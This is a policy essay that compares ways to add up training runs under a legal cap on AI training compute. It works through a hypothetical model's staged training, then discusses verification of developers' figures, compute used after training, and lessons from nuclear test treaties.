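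There is a good case for treating an ensemble as one unit. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) notes that the formula for task arithmetic on weights is the same as its formula for combining the models' scores for the next token. If a rule counted combined weights but ignored combined scores, a developer could avoid the cap by doing the same addition on the scores. The developer might even get a better result, since in the FlexOlmo experiments averaging predictions recovered 45 per cent of the gain from joint training, while averaging weights recovered only 18 per cent.

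The objection to counting connected models as one unit is that a company could breach a training cap by connecting two lawful products. Many products use several models. A chatbot might pass a spoken question to a transcription model, a sum to a mathematics model and the draft answer to a safety filter. Under the European guidelines, a model built into a larger AI system remains a separate model with its own provider, and the company that sells the system has separate duties for the system.

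A workable rule is to count models as one unit if they jointly choose each token, with the training compute of any shared ancestor counted once. Models that average their predictions at every step meet this test because they produce a single text together, which requires a common set of tokens and closely connected machines. Models that only exchange finished text should count separately, as two companies' chatbots would if a user copied an answer from one into the other.

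This boundary leaves some room for evasion. A developer could send each whole question to the most suitable of several specialist models. In the FlexOlmo experiments, this recovered 27 per cent of the gain when the choice of specialist was fairly good, and 21 per cent when another model made the choice. Specialists that exchange text about a problem might do better, and a cap on training compute would not count the compute used in that exchange.

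## Ways to write an aggregation rule for a compute cap

A legislature that wants to cap training compute at 10²⁵ FLOP can choose among five broad kinds of aggregation rule. It can limit each training run, add up the runs within a time window, add up all the runs in a model's ancestry, give each developer or computing site a budget, or limit each stage of training as well as the total. The choice of rule can determine whether a given model is lawful.

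A hypothetical developer pretrained a model with 100 billion parameters from January to April. In May, the developer downloaded a much larger model, built before the cap took effect, and used it as a teacher model to generate 3 trillion tokens of text. The developer kept 2 trillion of those tokens for continued pretraining in June, then spent July and August on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

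| Work | Tokens | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Continued pretraining | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 10 billion | 0.006 × 10²⁴ | 10.206 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ | 11.206 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the synthetic data | 3 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 17.206 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 20 trillion | 120 × 10²⁴ | 137.206 × 10²⁴ |

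The rules give these results, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, in which the cap is 10:

| Rule | Compute counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each run | 9.0, the largest run | Lawful |
| Twelve-month window | 11.2 | Unlawful, unless the later stages wait until late January |
| Sum over ancestry | 11.2 | Unlawful |
| Sum over ancestry, plus data generation | 17.2 | Unlawful |
| Annual budget equal to the cap | 17.2, plus the developer's other work | Unlawful |
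| Stage limits and a limit on the sum | 11.2, and each stage separately | Unlawful |

A good rule gives the same result when the developer does the same training on different dates, in smaller pieces or under another name. Prohibiting this particular model doesn't make a rule good, since a lower cap would also prohibit it.

### A limit on each run

A single training run is the easiest unit to check in advance. The developer knows the model's size and the amount of training data, so an inspector can estimate the compute and block the run if it would exceed the cap.

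*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal of this kind, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval in advance. Post-training covers runs after a model's pretraining and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the ones whose weights are public, but they can forbid large modifications to them.

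The draft's definitions don't provide for adding successive runs together. Nine post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same weights total 8.1 × 10²³, about eight times the limit, though each run is below it. The draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors at the facility to notice this. They must approve every run above 10²² FLOP in writing, and either side can refuse. An inspector who sees the ninth request for the same model may well refuse it. But a developer can't know beforehand when an inspector will object, and two inspectors may disagree about the same series.

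The draft's definition of a run is broad in that it includes large searches in which a developer trains with many different settings to find the best ones. A group of trial runs could therefore count as a single run, whereas a count of the final model's lineage would leave out the discarded trials.

For the invented model, the limit on each run leaves out everything after April. That omission mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. In this example, pretraining accounts for 80 per cent of the lineage compute, or 52 per cent if the count includes the synthetic data.

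Other proposed caps differ widely in size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four of them specify numbers. The four are the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Prohibits speeds above | Requires licences or monitoring above |
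|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | No figure | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100 chips |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The invented model would be far over the first limit, slightly over the second if the count includes its later stages, and well under the other two. Only the draft treaty sets a separate figure for post-training. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they use. This avoids having to add up runs, but someone has to judge whether each modification increases capability.

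### A time window

A rule with a twelve-month window would add up all the training compute a model received in any twelve-month period. It suits models that stay in service for years. Small updates drop out of the count after a year, so they never push an old model over the cap, and the developer doesn't need to keep records forever.

All of the invented model's training took place within eight months, so a twelve-month window includes the full 11.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer instead postponed the three later stages from June to late January, the first three weeks of pretraining, roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a steady pace, would fall outside the window. The remaining pretraining and the later stages would total about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is lawful. The developer could therefore comply by delaying the later stages by less than eight months.

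The delay also need not leave chips idle, because a developer can use them to train another model while the first one waits. A factory that puts off installing a dryer, by contrast, loses production in the meantime. The main drawback for the developer is releasing the first model later, which may matter a great deal to a company in close competition and very little to others.

A rule could link training stages by the time between them, as is done for peaceful nuclear explosions, and treat two stages as connected if less than 90 days separate them. All the compute in the chain would then count toward the cap, however long the chain became. But a developer that updates its model every month would keep adding to the same total, and could reset it to zero by pausing for 91 days. The dates don't measure what the weights have retained from earlier training.

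The records need only list each run's dates, the compute it used and the model it trained. A regulator mainly has to check that the developer hasn't moved a run's date.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, the industry's own counting standard, recommends that a developer with several variants of one base model above a threshold report only the best one in each period, for example every six months. This saves paperwork under a reporting threshold, but it wouldn't work under a cap, because every variant over the limit is unlawful, not only the best one.

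### A sum over ancestry

The third rule counts every run that contributed weights to the model, and counts each run once. Under this rule, the invented model's total is 11.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether the developer works continuously, pauses for a year or moves the weights to another country. The developer can also track how much compute remains under the cap. After pretraining, 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP remains, so the developer knows in April that 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of continued pretraining would be unlawful.

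The main gap is compute that contributes to the model through text written by another model. The rule should therefore include the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the teacher model used to write the data, which brings the total to 17.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether to include the teacher's own training is a harder question. Including it here would raise the total to nearly 14 times the cap.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests two ways to avoid dividing up the teacher's compute. A law could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for students by a factor of about ten, because distillation can save that much compute. Under a cap, the first method would ban even a tiny student of this teacher. The second would limit the invented model to 10²⁴ FLOP, but its pretraining alone used nine times that much. Neither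 method accounts for how much text the student took from its teacher, so both are better suited to deciding who has to report than to setting a cap.

An ancestry rule also causes trouble for models that predate it. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the rule took effect is already at five times the cap, so the rule would prohibit all further training, including fine-tuning to correct a safety fault. Such models need a separate allowance, like the post-training limit in the draft treaty.

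Legislators might want to exempt small additions to any model. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this from a published scaling law in which a model's error falls with the 0.15th power of compute. The random variation in the error is about 1 per cent, so they look for an improvement of 2 per cent, which they consider large enough to be real:

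extra compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 per cent

Their rule adds up several rounds of fine-tuning, which the European one-third test doesn't clearly do. The later stages of the invented model use 24.5 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, so they would count. With only a tenth as much reinforcement learning, the figure would be 14.5 per cent and they wouldn't count. The model would then be lawful because its counted total would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the full sum is 10.3 × 10²⁴. In general, the exemption lets a developer exceed the cap by up to 15 per cent.

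The scaling law also covers only general text prediction, so it doesn't capture the skills that targeted training can add. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that one method greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of its pretraining compute. A cap that counts every addition of compute is simpler and safer.

Exact counting conventions matter more for a sum than for a single run, because small errors can decide the result. If the developer had cancelled the continued pretraining, the total would have been 10.006 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.06 per cent over the cap. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent, such as leaving out some minor operations, and this could make the model lawful. A cap should therefore list the operations that may be ignored, so that developers can't choose the approximation that suits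 them.

The forum and the draft treaty also treat numerical precision differently. The forum counts every operation as one, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The treaty uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, it counts as two, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower a developer's total under either standard.

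The forum's standard for combined models is too narrow for a cap. It counts separately trained models as one if the developer trains them further after joining them. That includes a Branch-Train-MiX model but perhaps not a FlexOlmo one, whose experts need no joint training. An ancestry rule has to add up the experts' compute whether or not the developer trains the combined model further.

To check the sum, a regulator needs a record for every saved set of weights, listing its identifier, identifying the weights it came from, and stating the compute used up to that point. For synthetic data, the regulator needs a similar record of which model generated it and how many tokens that model generated, including those the developer threw away.

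### A budget for each developer or site

A budget limits all the computing that a company or data centre does in a given period. Its advantage is that the regulator doesn't need to know what the computers were doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies renting out computers should estimate each customer's total compute. That total is an upper bound on the compute used for any one task. If a customer used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, the provider can rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on those machines without seeing the code or the data.

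The same breadth makes a budget a poor substitute for a cap on models. A chatbot with 100 billion parameters that processes 50 trillion tokens a year uses 10²⁵ FLOP just to serve its customers. A budget equal to the cap would force the company to choose between running its product and training a new one, while a budget ten times larger would let it train a single model with ten times the compute the cap allows.

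The law could apply the budget only to AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests two ways to separate development from other uses. Cloud companies could classify their customers' work, or manufacturers could lock some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. The regulator would then have to examine only the remaining computers.

A budget can also miss a model that several companies build together. If one company pretrains the invented model and another does the later stages, the first uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second uses 2.2 × 10²⁴, or 8.2 × 10²⁴ if it also generates the data, so each stays within its own budget. Combining the compute of companies with the same owner doesn't solve this if the companies are unrelated.

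The limits on processing speed in the table above allow a fixed amount of compute per period. A computer running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second needs about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one running at 10¹⁹ needs more than three years. The draft treaty requires monitoring for any connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need a week to reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Splitting the work into small runs doesn't shorten that time, so the limit on chips partly covers split training that the limits on runs miss.

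The records for a site are mainly lists of hardware. The draft treaty requires a register of each large group of chips, with its location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, updated every 90 days. Owners must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that if the law limits only how much computing power someone may own, a verifier can ask for such a declaration and then look for undeclared machines.

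### Stage limits with a limit on the sum

The last rule sets a limit for each kind of training and another for the total. For example, it could cap the total over the model's ancestry at 10²⁵ FLOP and each run after pretraining at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the draft treaty.

Continued pretraining is hard to classify. If it counts as part of the pretraining run, that run used 10.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the pretraining limit. If it counts as post-training, it used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit for a post-training run. The developer could get under both limits by calling it post-training and splitting it into two runs of 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the total would still be 11.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is over the limit on the sum, so the model would be unlawful.

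The limit on the sum therefore prevents most of the gain from splitting or relabelling. The stage limits serve other purposes. A limit on post-training can apply to old models that exceed the total, provided the regulator adds up all the training since the cap took effect. A limit on reinforcement learning can address dangers that arise when a model uses tools during training, which was OpenAI's concern in August 2026. Data generation could also have its own limit, because a developer that buys text from another company may know the number of tokens but not the compute used to generate them.

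The drawback of this rule is its complexity. Legislators have to choose several numbers and revise them as methods change, and developers will argue about which stage a method belongs to. To settle these arguments, the regulator needs the training code and data as well as the ancestry records. It can often apply the other rules without the code and data.

On balance, the main limit should be the one on compute summed over a model's ancestry, including data generation. It is the only one of these limits that gives the same result for the same training, however the developer schedules or labels it. A separate limit for old models is worth the extra complexity. Site budgets are better as a check on the developer's figures than as the cap itself.

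### Checking the figures

Site totals are useful because they show how much computing the developer's declarations leave unexplained. If the developer owns 5,000 H100s and runs them all year at half their top speed for 16-bit numbers, they perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented model and its synthetic data account for 22 per cent of that. The rest may be experiments and serving customers, but 13 per cent of the year's computing would be enough to train a secret second model with 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule that out, the developer would have to explain more than 87 per cent of the total.

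*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a data centre could keep a register of its work and show that a large enough share of its chips' running hours did not go to a large training run. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared task in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the task took place.

Inspectors could also test a model's ancestry by repeating part of a training run. They would start from one saved set of weights, train on the declared data, and see whether they get the next saved set, apart from small numerical differences. If the developer had named the wrong starting weights, the results wouldn't match. Checking 1 per cent of the invented model's continued pretraining would take 100 H100s about three days.

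Another method limits the speed of connections between small groups of chips. In a large training run, chips normally have to exchange updates to the weights constantly, which a slow connection prevents. Chips with slow connections can still be used to answer customers' questions, but they can also be used to generate synthetic data. This method therefore works better for a cap on large training runs than for a cap that also covers data generation.

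An aggregation rule can't count training runs that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify data centres equivalent to about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A centre with 1,000 looks much more like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. On the assumptions above, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days and 1,000 reach it in less than eight months, so a centre that satellites might miss could break the cap within a year.

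Sales records narrow the search for hidden chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Hidden chips become a bigger problem if the cap falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was. If a legislature lowered the cap at the same rate, then after two years 1,000 hidden chips could reach it in 26 days. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive than counting operations.

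### Compute used after training

The most serious objection to all five rules is that a model can improve after training. A developer can let it reason for longer, or have it make many attempts at a problem and choose the best. Both use more inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the effect:

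effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

A lawful model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that uses 100 times as much inference would then perform like one trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

Extra inference helps most in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 100 times as much training, and they expect little improvement beyond that except in mathematics and coding. Ord warns that these limits offer only temporary reassurance, because developers are quickly finding ways to use more inference before the gains level off.

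The extra inference also costs money on every task. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. A cap on training would therefore still restrict how widely anyone could use the strongest systems. This gives some protection against mass misuse, but little against an attacker who needs to solve one difficult problem.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusual amounts of inference into training compute and adding the result to the model's total. Their baseline for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If a request uses 1,000 times more, the model counts as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. But a model of that size uses roughly 10¹¹ FLOP for a single token, so an ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens would already seem to use 1,000 times too much. A workable version would have to define a normal reply length, which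 varies by task.

A single unit is also harder to define for inference than for training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that it isn't always clear what counts as a single run of inference. Several people can work on parts of a problem at the same time, and one AI system can store its results for another to use later. A law could apply the same kinds of window and ancestry rules to these pieces, but there would be vastly more pieces than training runs. Ord also notes that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a limit on inference depends on how each person uses a model, so the same model could be lawful for one user and not for another.

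He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, for example 10²⁴ FLOP when the threshold for other models is 10²⁶. Under a cap of 10²⁵, the same ratio would limit reasoning models to 10²³. That would ban DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit on reinforcement learning would be less drastic, since much of the ability to benefit from long reasoning comes from that stage of training.

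An aggregation rule can cover some inference, because developers use it to train the next model. Ord describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible moves at each turn. It was then trained to predict the results of those searches without doing them. Each repetition of this process made it stronger. The searches would count under a rule that includes data generation, but not under one that counts only changes to the weights.

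Defenders of compute thresholds usually answer the wider objection by giving the thresholds a modest role. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler treat them as a way to find models that deserve closer study, and expect regulators to update them and add other measures. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, likewise keeps them as a first filter and reviews 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. The technology behind 15 of these methods is already in commercial service, but he finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Giving thresholds a modest role is a convincing answer for a reporting duty, where a regulator can investigate a model further, but a weaker one for a cap, because nobody investigates a model that the cap allows.

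Scher and colleagues instead set the cap low enough to leave a margin. They argue that governments must stop training before it produces a model whose use alone could cause a catastrophe, because controlling that use would require much more intrusive inspection. The margin protects against increased inference only until it is used up, and nobody can measure in advance how large it needs to be.

### What a compute cap can borrow from the treaties

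Limiting both the parts and the total, as the nuclear treaties did, is useful for training compute, but here the limit on the total would matter most. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty allowed a group total ten times the limit on each explosion, because the main danger was one large explosion. In training, the danger comes from the total compute that one model accumulates, so a generous limit on that total would defeat the cap's purpose. Scher and colleagues cite the 150 kt limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for numerical caps. Their note on that precedent omits the rule in the treaty's 1990 protocol that adds together explosions within the same test, and their own limits lack such a rule.

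Advance declaration suits training because developers plan their runs and can estimate the compute. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what companies could disclose before a large run, including its dates, expected compute, data and expected capabilities. For an aggregation rule, the declaration should also name the starting weights and the compute already used to train them. The draft treaty goes further by requiring all the code and data, but it lets officials approve a set of small changes beforehand. A developer that wanted to extend the run or add a stage would have to declare again, much as a state had to report an added explosive charge.

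The treaty's most distinctive device, a higher total in return for measuring each part, doesn't apply directly to AI training, because measuring four training stages accurately doesn't make their combined effect any safer. But accurate measurement could justify a smaller safety margin. If a developer's own estimates may be wrong by 30 per cent, the law could require its estimate to stay below 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP so that the true figure stays within the cap. A developer that let inspectors measure every run to within 5 per cent could go up to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By accepting inspection, the second developer would gain nearly a quarter more usable compute under the same cap.
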